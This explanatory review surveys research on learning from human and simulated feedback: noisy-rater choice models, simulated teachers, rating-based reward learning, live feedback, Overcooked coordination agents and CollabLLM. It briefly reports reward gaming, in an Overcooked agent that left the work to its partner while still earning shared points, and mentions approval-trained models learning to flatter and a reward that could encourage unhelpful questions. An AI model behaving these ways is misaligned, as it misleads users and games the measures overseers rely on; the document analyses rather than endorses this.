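R_A and R_B are the returns of the two clips, and β (beta) sets how reliably the rater picks the better one. Suppose clip A has a return of 10 and clip B has 8. The rater picks A about 88% of the time with β = 1 and about 62% of the time with β = 0.25. At β = 0 the rater picks at random, and as β grows the chance of picking the better clip approaches 100%. Only the difference between the returns matters, so clips worth 2 and 0 give the same percentages. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports a justification for this model from the principle of maximum entropy. Roughly, the model is the most random way of choosing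 that still achieves a given average reward, so it assumes as little as possible about the rater.

To train the reward model, the program minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. If the model predicts a return of 9 for both clips, it gives each a 50% probability of being chosen, and the loss is 0.69. If the rater picks A, training raises the prediction for A and lowers the one for B. When the predictions reach 10 and 8, the loss is 0.13. If another rater then picks B, the loss on that answer is 2.13, and training on it moves the predictions closer together. Over many answers, the gap settles where the model's probability for A matches how often raters choose A.

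The program usually assumes that β is 1. If the rater's β is actually 0.25, A wins 62% of the time and the program infers a gap of 0.5 instead of 2. But every other gap also shrinks to a quarter, so the best behaviour under the true reward is still the best under the learned one. This kind of noise mainly slows learning. At β = 1, a majority of three answers picks the better clip about 96% of the time, whereas at β = 0.25 it takes around 43 answers to reach 95%. That is a lot of extra work for human raters, since even an ordinary walking robot needs more than 700 comparisons, according to Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

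### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives every rater the same β on every question from the first clip to the last. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that real feedback is personal, contextual and dynamic. The situations an expert can judge reliably may differ from those a novice can. A doctor may examine an AI system's information more carefully than someone using an assistant on their phone. People also learn about the agent as they give feedback, and their energy and motivation change.

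Their position paper lists research questions, so it doesn't show how much damage the simple formula does. Some of these differences should be fairly harmless. If one rater is noisier than another, the program can still recover the right order from both. Errors do damage when they lean in one direction, because more answers then only make the program more confident in the wrong reward. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) makes the related point that if the noisy-choice model can't explain what people do when the reward is known, nobody can use it to infer the correct reward from their behaviour.

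A rater's changing standards affect ratings more than pairwise choices. Someone who has watched the agent improve may rate a clip "bad" after rating a similar one "good" half an hour earlier, which gives the program contradictory labels. In a pairwise choice, the rater judges both clips at the same moment, so a stricter standard applies to both.

Lindner and El-Assady concede that researchers use simple models because they make learning tractable, and that realistic models will make learning harder. They call B-Pref a promising step but point out that its simulated flaws aren't based on human data or research into cognitive biases.

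### The flawed teachers of B-Pref

Lee and colleagues built B-Pref because earlier researchers had mostly tested their algorithms with a perfect scripted teacher. B-Pref's main comparison tests two algorithms on four simulated robot tasks with six teachers, repeating each combination ten times. The resulting 480 training runs would be far too many for people to supervise. Each imperfect teacher has only one flaw, to isolate its effect.

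| Teacher | How it answers | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher true return | Fairly efficient learning |
| Stochastic | Follows the noisy-choice formula with β = 1 | Often poor |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time | Often poor |
| Skip | Refuses to choose when both clips are bad | Better than the oracle on the hard walking task |
| Equal | Calls two clips equal when their returns are close | Better than the oracle on the hard walking task |
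| Myopic | Gives earlier steps less weight | Plotted but not discussed |

The hard walking task uses a four-legged robot. A teacher who declines to choose can be more useful than one who is always right, probably because the oracle picks a winner even when the returns are 10.01 and 10, and the reward model learns to exaggerate the difference. An "equal" label instead pulls the two predictions together. *RIME* (2024), a later method for noisy preferences, describes the same teacher with a threshold that rises with the agent's average return. If a clip lasts a twentieth of an episode and the average return is 400, the teacher treats any two clips less than 2 points apart as equal. Giving human raters an "about the same" button is an easy way to use this result.

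The myopic teacher multiplies each reward by 0.9 for every step between it and the end of the clip. Suppose one robot stands still for 40 steps and then earns 1 per step for the last 10, while a second earns 1 per step for 40 steps and then stops for 10. The true returns are 10 and 40, but the myopic teacher scores them 6.5 and 3.4, so it prefers the first robot. Because it will make the same choice however often the program asks, this flaw is in principle worse than random error, although Lee and colleagues single out only the stochastic and mistaken teachers as harmful. The damage from myopia depends on how often the start and end of a clip differ, and they differ little when a robot walks steadily.

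The 10% error rate is harsher than it looks because the teacher is as likely to get an obvious pair wrong as a close one. When the returns differ by 10, the wrong answer has a probability of about 1 in 22,000 under the noisy-choice formula. If the reward model has already learned that gap, a single wrong answer produces a loss of 10, compared with 2.13 when the gap is 2. People occasionally make careless mistakes, but they probably make most of their mistakes on close pairs.

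The stochastic teacher is also hard to interpret, because its error rate depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling all the rewards in a task doesn't change what the agent should do, but at β = 1 it raises the teacher's chance of choosing correctly between our two clips from 88% to 98%. The same setting can therefore simulate a careful rater on one task and a careless one on another, and the benchmark gives no evidence of which is closer to a person.

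The way algorithms choose questions could make real raters' answers even noisier. On the four-legged robot, the agent learned best when the program asked about the pairs with the most uncertain predictions, even though the teacher rated more of those pairs as equal. If such pairs also look alike to people, choosing questions this way will produce more human errors. At β = 1, a teacher comparing returns of 10 and 9.9 gives the right answer only 52.5% of the time.

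### Learning from ratings

Unlike a choice between two clips, a rating shows whether a clip is any good, and the rater only has to watch one clip at a time. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) propose R4, a method for learning from ratings.

R4 groups the clips by rating and draws one from each group. The reward model predicts their returns, the program ranks the predictions, and training reduces the average squared difference between rank and rating. Suppose the program draws clips rated 0 (bad), 1 (neutral) and 2 (good), and the model predicts returns of 3, 5 and 4. The ranks are 0, 2 and 1, so the loss is (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.67. It falls to zero once the good clip has a higher predicted return than the neutral one. (The program uses a smoothed version of ranking, since ordinary ranks jump from one whole number to the next and give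 the network no direction in which to improve.)

An earlier method, RbRL, needs fixed boundaries between the classes and pulls every clip in a class towards the same predicted return, so a barely good clip and an excellent one in the same class end up with similar predictions. R4 only requires the classes to be in the right order.

A script rated each clip by the range its true return fell into. On six simulated robot tasks, R4 performed at least as well as RbRL and three methods that learn from choices, and on four of them its final returns were significantly higher than all of theirs. But the script could draw distinctions that no person could. For the two-legged walking task, it began with 16 classes, and the boundaries between the lowest classes were only 10 points apart on a scale that runs to 1,000. For a humanoid robot learning to stand, one boundary was at 0.01.

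### Eight people and a script

Tests with people are less common than they should be. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review by Muslimani and Taylor, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the preference-based algorithms proposed between 2012 and 2024 on anyone but themselves. Even papers with human participants may rely on simulation for the main result. Kompatscher and colleagues let raters compare whole groups of clips, and their reported 69% gain in the agent's final return comes from simulated raters. Their human experts supplied 86.7% more preferences than when they compared ordinary pairs of clips, which is a gain in the amount of feedback rather than in the agent's return.

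For R4, Kharyal and colleagues recruited eight participants, seven of them from computing fields. Seven people rated clips of Reacher, in which a robot arm moves its tip to a target, and six rated clips of Hopper, a one-legged hopping robot. Participants chose their own rating scales, could replay or skip clips, and could add a lower score if a clip was worse than any they had seen. The session took about an hour. The researchers then used 100 of each person's ratings to train five reward models, and trained a new agent on each.

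The participants rated clips differently from the script. They used between 4 and 12 rating classes. The script put equal numbers of clips in each class, but some participants put only one clip in a class. People also often gave different ratings to clips with similar true returns, while the script gave the same rating to all clips whose returns fell within a class's range.

The loss in performance was nonetheless small, judging by the results Kharyal and colleagues report for the two experiments. They compared human and simulated ratings only on Reacher, where returns are negative and closer to zero is better.

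| Final return on Reacher | Simulated ratings | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| R4 | −19.9 | −27.7 |
| RbRL | −39.1 | −44.6 |

If the two sets of runs are comparable, R4 scored about 8 points lower with human ratings than with scripted ones, a drop of less than half its lead over RbRL. There were too few participants to measure the drop precisely, but R4 did better than RbRL with both kinds of ratings. R4 also clearly outperformed RbRL with human ratings on Hopper, which had no simulated comparison. Its average final return there was 1,410, against 724 for RbRL.

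These results are compatible with the evidence that simulated teachers can mislead, despite the apparent conflict. In the example from Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, an algorithm that learned from "good" and "bad" verdicts did well with an oracle, but people later got better results by giving advice. The choice between verdicts and advice depends on how much effort each takes and how well people understand it, which tests with a script can't measure. (A language model standing in for a user adds errors of its own.) R4 and RbRL, by contrast, receive exactly the same human ratings, so anything that makes rating hard for people affects both. The human study didn't include methods that learn from choices, so R4's advantage over them is less certain than its advantage over RbRL.

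The human study also made the participants unusually similar to the script. Before the participants started, the researchers explained what good and bad behaviour looked like. For Hopper, they gave a complete ranking from worst to best: falling at once, standing briefly, hopping once, and hopping several times without falling. The participants were therefore applying the designers' standard, and people who had to work out for themselves what the robot should do might have disagreed more.

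Kharyal and colleagues suggest that the different ratings for equal-return clips show the value of human feedback, which can capture preferences that the reward leaves out. This is possible, because the instructions for Reacher described slow, controlled movement as good, and some participants may have given it more weight than the reward does. But the differences could equally be noise. Asking people to rate the same clips twice would help distinguish the two, because a preference should show up both times. In either case, the study couldn't have detected the value of such preferences, because it scored every agent by the built-in reward, and by that measure no rater can do better than one who agrees with the script.

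### Fifty people giving live feedback

*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) tested a more demanding form of rating on 50 adults with no training in the tasks or algorithms. Each participant watched an agent learn a game and continuously rated its performance by moving a mouse over a window. The ratings ran from −1 to 1, according to *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), a successor that learns from preferences instead. GUIDE adds these ratings to the game's own reward, a method called reward shaping.

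In Find Treasure, the agent explores a maze it can only partly see, losing 1 point per step and gaining 10 for finding the treasure. In Hide-and-Seek, it has to catch a fleeing opponent. The third game is a version of Atari Bowling. The game rewards in the two mazes are sparse, so the agent learns little from them until it first succeeds, whereas a person can see straight away whether it is searching sensibly.

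In GUIDE, each person gave feedback for ten minutes while a neural network learned to predict their score for each situation and action. The network then supplied the feedback for another ten minutes, so GUIDE's simulated expert is a model of how a particular person scores.

On the two maze games, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30% higher than the same learning algorithm's without human feedback, and it reached the unaided algorithm's level in half the time. It also beat an improved version of Deep TAMER, an older method that relies only on the trainer's scores, by up to 40 percentage points averaged over all 50 trainers. All the methods did about equally well on Bowling. Exploration probably explains part of the benefit. After two minutes of feedback, agents guided by the higher-scoring participants were uncovering the maze faster than unaided ones, although this difference had mostly disappeared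 by the end.

It is less clear how much the imitated trainer added. Zhang and colleagues show examples of sensible scores on games it hadn't seen, but they don't report an experiment in which the feedback stopped after ten minutes and the agent kept learning from the game reward alone. An imitation also reproduces its trainer's habits. If someone gives a score near +1 whenever the agent keeps moving, the score cancels the penalty for taking time, and the agent could earn almost as much by wandering as by hurrying to the treasure. Language models that learn from users' approval can learn to flatter in much the same way.

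The researchers also trained agents with a hand-written script that rewarded exploration while the target was out of sight and closeness to the target once it was visible. They treat the script's results as an upper limit because the script had expert knowledge and gave feedback without noise or delay. Agents trained by people did worse, but the gap was smaller for the 15 participants who had scored highest on a set of cognitive tests. This suggests that trainers differ in ways that an average over all 50 participants doesn't show.

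Skill at mental rotation and at fitting shapes together best predicted a trainer's success. Both plausibly help people judge movement through a maze, although people who do well on timed puzzles may also have more experience with video games. The printed correlation between overall test ranking and the agent's performance is above 1, which is impossible, so the strength of the relationship is unknown.

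Reaction time mattered in Hide-and-Seek, the fastest-moving of the games. GUIDE uses the same delay for every trainer, two seconds for Bowling and one second for the mazes. The researchers chose these delays by trying the system themselves. If someone takes a second and a half to respond in a maze, GUIDE applies their score to what the agent did half a second after the behavior they were judging. In a chase, the agent may have turned round in that time. Measuring each person's delay beforehand might remove much of this disadvantage.

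### Which human traits matter

R4's mathematics helps to explain why it copes with inconsistent people. For any clip, the expected loss splits into two parts:

expected loss = (predicted rank − average rating)² + variance of the ratings

The reward model can't change the variance, so it does best by matching the average rating. Suppose a rater gives a good clip a rating of 2 in 60% of cases and 0 in the rest, and always gives a slightly worse clip a 1. The good clip loses the comparison 40% of the time, but its average of 1.2 is higher. In practice people rate each clip once, so the model has to average across similar clips. A mistake in a class with a single clip is more serious, because R4 uses that clip in every draw.

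Kharyal and colleagues tested this on a balancing task by randomly moving some of the script's ratings up or down one class. R4 with 80% of the ratings changed did about as well as RbRL with 10% changed. Random errors like these average out, though. A rater who mistakes "good" for "very good" half the time, and the reverse just as often, is much easier to learn from than one who consistently overrates fast movement.

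Algorithms can evidently tolerate random error when most mistakes are small and there are enough judgements, even though the wrong answers in B-Pref did older methods a lot of harm. They can also tolerate people using different scales, at least when each person trains a separate reward model, as in R4's study. A program that pooled the ratings would have to treat a 4 from someone using four classes differently from a 4 from someone using twelve. The traits that mattered in GUIDE were spatial skill and speed, which affect whether a live score is right and whether it is applied to the right action. Both should matter less for a rater who can pause and replay the clip.

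Consistent bias may be the most serious trait, but the evidence for its effect comes from theory and scripted teachers. Fatigue and changing standards are also largely untested. GUIDE's participants gave feedback for ten minutes per game, and R4's rated a fixed set of clips for less than an hour. Those who completed a workload questionnaire, which the researchers added after the first three participants, rated the workload at only 2.05 out of 7 on average. A rater who judges a changing agent for several days could find the work much harder.

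Both studies scored the agents by the game's or simulator's own measure of success, so it is still unknown whether human values and context improve the result. Asking the raters to judge the finished agents would be a better test, because a person might prefer to work with an agent trained on their ratings even if it earned less of the built-in reward than one trained by a script.

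## Game partners trained on models of human players

To find out whether people prefer working with one agent over another, researchers need a task that a person and an agent do together. Many use a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, which Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built for this purpose in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks in a shared kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it on a dish and deliver it. Both players get 20 points for each soup. At each step, a player can move one square, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of them. The score depends on how well the agent and the person work together, whereas the robot arms worked alone in their tests.

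### Conventions that a partner doesn't share

The simplest way to train an agent for a two-player game is self-play, in which it practises with copies of itself. Self-play has produced agents that beat experts at Go without playing any people during training. Carroll and colleagues argue that this works because Go is competitive. If the agent prepares for the best reply and the opponent makes a mistake, the agent does better than it expected. In a cooperative game, a partner's unexpected choice lowers the score for both players. In their example, an agent makes a move that should earn 8 points and gets only 1, because its partner doesn't follow the agent's plan.

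This can happen even when neither player makes a mistake. In a kitchen called Coordination Ring, the cooks walk round a central counter. Both can go clockwise or both can go anticlockwise, and the two conventions work equally well, but cooks who choose differently block each other. If a completed trip scores 1 and a blocked one scores 0, the game looks like this:

| | Partner goes clockwise | Partner goes anticlockwise |
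|---|---|---|
| Agent goes clockwise | 1 | 0 |
| Agent goes anticlockwise | 0 | 1 |

Suppose an agent in self-play goes clockwise with probability p and anticlockwise otherwise. Its copy uses the same p, so their average score is p² + (1 − p)², the probability that they choose the same direction. This is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and 0.52 at p = 0.6, so an agent that happens to lean clockwise scores higher by leaning further. Training takes it to p = 1, and takes an agent that starts out leaning anticlockwise to p = 0. Both get perfect scores with their own copies, but they never complete a trip when they play each other. The clockwise agent would do just as badly with a person who always walks anticlockwise.

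In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in the full game. They trained ten agents by self-play from different random starting points, then scored each agent with a copy of itself and with the other nine, a test called cross-play.

| Kitchen | What the cooks must coordinate | Score with own copy | Score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
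| Cramped Room | Moving around each other in a small space | 253 | 187 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Who does which job, from separate rooms | 500 | 499 |
| Coordination Ring | Which way to walk | 287 | 41 |
| Forced Coordination | Passing ingredients and dishes between rooms | 200 | 10 |
| Counter Circuit | Which way to walk, and whether to pass onions over the counter | 158 | 32 |

In Coordination Ring, agents made about 14 soups when paired with copies of themselves but only two when paired with each other. In Asymmetric Advantages, they made almost as many with each other as with their copies, probably because each cook has a separate room and can make soup without the other.

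Real players can also watch each other and adapt. Suppose a pair makes ten trips, and neither knows at the start which way the other will go. The table gives the average number of completed trips.

| | Person keeps to one direction | Person copies the agent's last direction |
|---|---|---|
| Agent keeps to one direction | 5 | 9.5 |
| Agent copies the person's last direction | 9.5 | 5 |

If only the person or only the agent adapts, the pair lose half a trip on average. If both adapt, a pair that start out mismatched keep switching directions at the same time and stay mismatched, so they also have to coordinate on who adapts. An agent that doesn't adapt can still score 9.5 if the person does, so a good team score doesn't prove that the agent is a good partner.

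### Practising with imitated players

Carroll and colleagues wanted their agent to practise with a partner that behaved more like a person. They recorded pairs of people playing online for about 1,200 steps. They discarded incomplete games and those that scored below roughly what one person could manage alone, which left 12 to 17 games per kitchen. They then trained a neural network to predict a player's next action from the situation, a form of imitation called behaviour cloning. The simulated players sometimes got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers made them act at random after three steps in the same position.

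The researchers used half the recordings to make the imitation that the agent practised with. They used the other half to make a second imitation, the human proxy, for testing the finished agent. Splitting the recordings is good practice, but both imitations were based on the same pool of players and made by the same method, so the practice partner probably resembled the proxy more than it resembled a real person.

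Training the agent only with a model that imitated human players didn't work in most kitchens, because the agent left the cooking to its partner and still received the shared points. The researchers therefore started with self-play, which pairs the agent with a copy of itself, and gradually replaced the copy with the human model.

Carroll and colleagues plot the scores for each kitchen without listing them, but the plots clearly show that self-play agents scored far lower with the human proxy than with their own copies. The agent that had practised with an imitation of human play did much better with the proxy. The quality of the imitation mattered a great deal. A planning program that chose its moves using a model of its partner did well when the model was exact, but it got stuck in loops when it planned around the practice imitation and then played with the proxy.

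Sixty people then each played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent trained with models that imitated human players scored significantly higher overall than the self-play agent and an agent from a small population that had trained together. It beat both in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. In Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages, it did better with people than people did with each other. It did less well in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where those models imitated people poorly.

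The advantage was smaller with people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned to work around the inflexible agents, which the proxy couldn't do. In Cramped Room, for instance, self-play agents kept to one route for delivering soup, and people learned to stay out of the way. But after the study with people, the researchers also improved the agents' training settings and reran only the simulations, so the two tests used different agents. This could account for some of the difference.

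They also removed 41 of the games with people, out of at most 300. In some, the participant did nothing or the game ended early, and in others the participant mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see what would break it. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over self-play was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Removing them makes sense for measuring how well the agent works with a willing partner, but an agent in everyday use will also meet people who want to test its limits.

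### Practising with a population of programs

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained a partner without recordings of people. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, starts with 32 self-play agents that differ only in their random starting points. It saves a copy of each agent before training, at about half its final score, and when fully trained, which gives 96 partners. A new agent then practises with these partners, which no longer learn.

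The fully trained partners follow different conventions, and the earlier versions have different levels of skill. The partners can't adapt, so the new agent has to adapt to them. For example, if half the partners always walk clockwise and half always walk anticlockwise, an agent that keeps to one direction completes an average of 5 trips out of 10, while one that watches and copies its partner completes 9.5.

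The agent needed to practise with unskilled partners as well as fully trained ones. When it played with a human proxy, the pair delivered 10.6 dishes per game, but only 4.7 if the agent had practised with fully trained partners alone. When it played with an untrained partner, the pair delivered 8.6 and 1.0 respectively. Increasing the training population from four self-play agents to 32 raised deliveries from 8.4 to 10.6, but increasing it further to 128 raised them only to 10.8.

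Strouse and colleagues had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each, with changing kitchens and partners, and paid them 10 cents per dish. Participants delivered significantly more dishes with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with any of the others, including one trained with models that imitated human players. After every second game, they said which of their last two partners they preferred and how strongly. They preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to each alternative, but the evidence for this preference was much stronger in the comparison with the self-play agent (p < 0.001) than in the comparison with the agent trained with human imitations (p = 0.047).

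Participants delivered about as many dishes with the agent trained on models of human players as with an agent from a population that had trained together, but they clearly preferred the first (p = 0.003). One participant wrote that some partners seemed to know to move around the participant, while others stayed stuck until the participant moved.

Nobody took part in training the Fictitious Co-Play agent, yet people still liked it best, which casts doubt on the view that agents need people in training to become good partners. The drone experiments had already suggested that human corrections might help because they add variety, which a program could perhaps supply. Carroll and colleagues considered a similar explanation for their own results and thought it unlikely, but they accepted that training on a wide enough range of situations might make up for most of the missing human data.

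The comparison with imitated players may have slightly favored Strouse and colleagues' method, because they recorded only about 12,000 player-steps per kitchen, a third as many as Carroll and colleagues. They do, however, report comparable results from their imitations.

A population of programs also can't include preferences that the game doesn't reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a player who dislikes onions and makes tomato soup, even though it takes many extra moves in that kitchen. Self-play agents learn to make only onion soup, so an agent that has practised with them spoils the player's plan. Recordings of human play could supply this preference if some of the players made tomato soup. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a known, fixed reward and may produce poor partners when people's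 approach to a task doesn't match that reward.

### Newer agents and their human partners

Later researchers have mostly tried to make the practice partners more varied. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) found that people follow several conventions in Overcooked. Its agent, CoMeDi, did slightly better with participants than an expert human partner did on average (p = 0.045).

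*Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) tested an agent called TALENTS with 119 people. It compared TALENTS with an agent trained on a plain population and with GAMMA, a method from *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) that uses a neural network to generate practice partners. The researchers limited the agents to the speed of an average human player. Without this limit, a fast agent could score well by doing most of the work itself. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either of the other agents. Participants also rated TALENTS higher than the agent trained on a plain population for fluency and trust, though stated trust is only loosely related to how people rely on an agent.

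Kang and colleagues made partners differ by penalising them for coming close to randomly chosen situations. A partner that loses points near one corner of the kitchen, for example, has to find another way to make soup. This produces competent partners with unusual habits. Blocking an essential step, such as picking up a dish, would make a partner useless, so the program gradually selects such steps for penalties less often. In Coordination Ring, the resulting agent scored 316 in cross-play, compared with 41 for self-play.

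Forty people each played 35 one-minute games, one with each of seven kinds of agent in each of five kitchens. The new agent scored highest in all five, had the fewest collisions per delivery, and got the best ratings for coordination. But Kang and colleagues tuned its penalty settings separately for each kitchen, while they used one set of method-specific settings for each of the other agents across all five. This probably gave the new agent some advantage.

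Varying the kitchen is another way to keep an agent from settling on one convention. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jha and colleagues got good results with people by using self-play alone and training on many different kitchens. This is the experiment Carroll and colleagues had said they would like to run. Zhang and colleagues combined varied kitchens with varied partners. They also trained their agent, CECP, to predict what the kitchen would look like one step later, which requires it to anticipate its partner's move.

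CECP adapts to its partner's skill, at least when the partner is a program. In one Coordination Ring situation, one pot needs one onion and a nearer pot needs two. With a skilled partner, CECP puts its onion in the nearer pot and leaves the last onion to the partner. With an unskilled partner, it more often fills the farther pot, so that at least one soup gets made.

Zhang and colleagues tested CECP with 73 people, who each played one game with each of six kinds of agent in one of two kitchens. CECP scored highest, even though it had never trained in either kitchen and four of the other agents had trained in the one where they were tested. Participants also rated CECP the most adaptable and the least frustrating.

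### Whether simulated partners pick the right agent

Testing agents with programs is much cheaper than testing them with people, so it matters whether the same agent would do best in both kinds of test. Four of these studies used both.

| Study | People | Kinds of agent they met | Best with simulated partners | Best with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | 60 | 3 | Trained with imitated players | Same overall, about level with a rival in two of five kitchens |
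| Strouse and colleagues | 114 | 5 | Fictitious Co-Play | Same overall |
| Kang and colleagues | 40 | 7 | State blocking | Same in all five kitchens |
| Zhang and colleagues | 73 | 6 | CECP | Same in both kitchens |

If the rankings with simulated partners and with people were unrelated, the same agent would come first in both in all four studies about once in 630 attempts (3 × 5 × 7 × 6). Simulated partners therefore seem useful for identifying the best agent. But the winner in every study was the researchers' proposed method, and a new method that won in simulation and then lost with people might never have been published.

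Simulated partners may be less reliable for ranking close competitors, which is harder than picking out a clear winner. Kang and colleagues found that the older methods did well only in particular kitchens, so their ranking depends on the kitchen. Strouse and colleagues used simulated partners to decide which agents to test with people. This saves money, but an agent that plays poorly with simulated partners and well with people would never be tested with people.

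*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) observes that researchers rarely test directly how well cross-play rankings predict results with people. It describes a planned study in which 100 people will play a different game alone and then with four kinds of agent, ten times each. The analysis will account for each person's skill. If the study ranks all four agents both by cross-play and by results with people, it could show whether the two rankings also agree below first place.

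### First meetings and long working relationships

People usually work together for much longer than these games last. Zhang and colleagues' participants played 200 steps with each agent, which takes about 40 seconds at the speed used in some other studies. Kang and colleagues' participants spent five minutes with each method, but the program drew the agent from five separately trained versions, so their partner's habits could change from one game to the next. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), which also describes TALENTS, used four-minute games partly because short ones leave little time for a team to adapt.

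The objection is serious because the ranking of the agents could change with experience. Suppose a person and one agent make six soups in every game, while the same person and another agent make four in the first game and half a soup more in each game after that. The second pair makes as many soups as the first in the fifth game, and their totals are equal after the ninth. In a study with only one game per agent, the first agent would score higher, but the second would be better for anyone who expects to play more than nine games.

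Some evidence suggests that practice affects human pairs and human-AI pairs differently. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), pairs of people improved over successive games of Overcooked as they developed a shared strategy. Scores with an AI partner stayed flat, even though people gradually took over more of the deliveries and left more of the onions to the agent. People also played repeatedly in *CooT* (2025), but only for about five minutes with each agent, over eight games.

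After a few weeks, a stubborn agent might be as good as an adaptive one, or better if the adaptive agent keeps changing direction at the same moment as the person. People learn to predict a partner that always walks clockwise, and in the ten-trip example they lose only half a trip by giving way. But they could also tire of always giving way, and a preference stated after a one-minute game can't capture that.

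Short games are a good test of a narrower question, which is how well an agent works with people it has just met. This matters because a robot in a shop or hospital would meet new people every day, and someone whose first few minutes with an agent go badly may not use it again. A real job may also involve several people at once, and *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) has begun to study this with teams of two people and one agent.

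To study a long working relationship, researchers would have to keep the same people and agent together for weeks and record who adapts to whom. They would also need to check whether people leave the right jobs to the agent, since over-reliance may develop only after a long run of good results. Familiarity makes an agent harder to replace. Someone who has spent months walking clockwise with one agent would keep bumping into a replacement that walks anticlockwise, even if the replacement did better with new partners.

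## Language-model assistants trained and tested with simulated users

In Overcooked, both partners know what counts as success. Someone who asks an assistant for help with a blog post may have only a rough idea of what they want, and the assistant has to find out by talking to them. Researchers usually train assistants for this by having them talk to simulated users, which are language models that pursue a goal the assistant can't see. Several recent studies have either compared simulated users with real people or tested the assistants trained with them on real people.

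### Rewarding a reply for where it leads

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to train chat assistants, mostly rewards each reply on its own. A confident guess can then score better than a question, even if the question would have saved the user several rounds of corrections. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead reward a reply for the conversation that follows it. Their program evaluates a possible reply in three steps:

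1. The assistant and a simulated user, played by GPT-4o-mini, continue the conversation from that reply for a few turns.
2. The program scores the whole conversation.
3. It repeats this with other simulated continuations and averages the scores.

The score for a conversation is:

R = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + judge's score

Task success compares the result with a known answer, for example by running the finished code on tests. Tokens are the fragments of words that language models read and write, so the second term is a penalty for long conversations, capped at 1. The judge is another language model, which rates how engaging the conversation was from 0 to 1.

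In one of the paper's examples, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model writes it immediately, but also converts the text to lower case and removes common words, which the user didn't want. CollabLLM asks about such choices first. Suppose guessing leads to working code in one of three simulated continuations, uses 1,500 tokens and is scored 0.4 by the judge, while asking leads to working code in two of three, uses 1,000 tokens and is scored 0.7. With the per-token penalty λ set to 0.0002, the reward is 0.33 − 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.43 for guessing and 0.67 − 0.20 + 0.70 = 1.17 for asking.

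If the question did nothing for the code, the reward would still be 0.83, because the judge rates the conversation highly and the conversation is shorter. The reward can therefore also train an assistant to ask questions that don't help. A test on questions labelled as ambiguous or clear shows some sign of this. CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the untrained model, but it answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%. If failing to ask about an ambiguous question is as bad as asking about a clear one, this is an improvement only when more than about a third of questions are ambiguous.

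Simulating every conversation to its end would take a lot of computation. Wu and colleagues found that simulating two turns ahead was a good compromise. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model, to be more likely to give the higher-scoring of two possible replies. The table compares the trained model with the untrained model and with the same untrained model instructed to ask questions, all tested with simulated users.

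| Measure | Untrained | Instructed to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the document to a target article (out of 100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code that passes its tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity when writing documents (out of 100) | 46 | 62 | 92 |

Wu and colleagues summarise the first three rows as an average improvement of 18.5% over the better of the other two models. That percentage is relative to low starting scores, and the absolute gains are 1.8, 2 and 4 points. Interactivity rose much more, but the reward included a score for engagement, so the rise mostly shows that the training worked as designed.

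### What paid writers thought of CollabLLM

The researchers then recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants, without knowing which. They exchanged at least eight messages with it, rated the conversation every three turns, and rated the document at the end.

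People spent 10.4% less time with CollabLLM than with the untrained model, and the paper reports a 17.6% gain in satisfaction. With CollabLLM, 56.9% of participants gave their document one of the highest scores, compared with 39.3% for the untrained model, and 63.8% found the assistant highly engaging, compared with 42.6%. These percentages fit groups of 58 and 61 people. If those were the group sizes, the difference in engagement is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.02), but the difference in document quality is borderline (p ≈ 0.055).

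Conversations averaged 28 minutes including breaks, so CollabLLM saved people roughly three minutes. The eight-turn minimum probably hid some differences in speed, since even an assistant that could have finished in four turns had to continue for eight. The written comments fit the theory behind the method. One person complained that the untrained model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". CollabLLM's users praised its questions, though one had to repeat information.

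This is good evidence that training with simulated users can produce an assistant that people like better, but it doesn't show that looking ahead was the reason. The participants never used a version trained to maximise the reward for each reply separately, so extra training of any kind on these tasks could account for some of the benefit.

### People in the simulated customer's place

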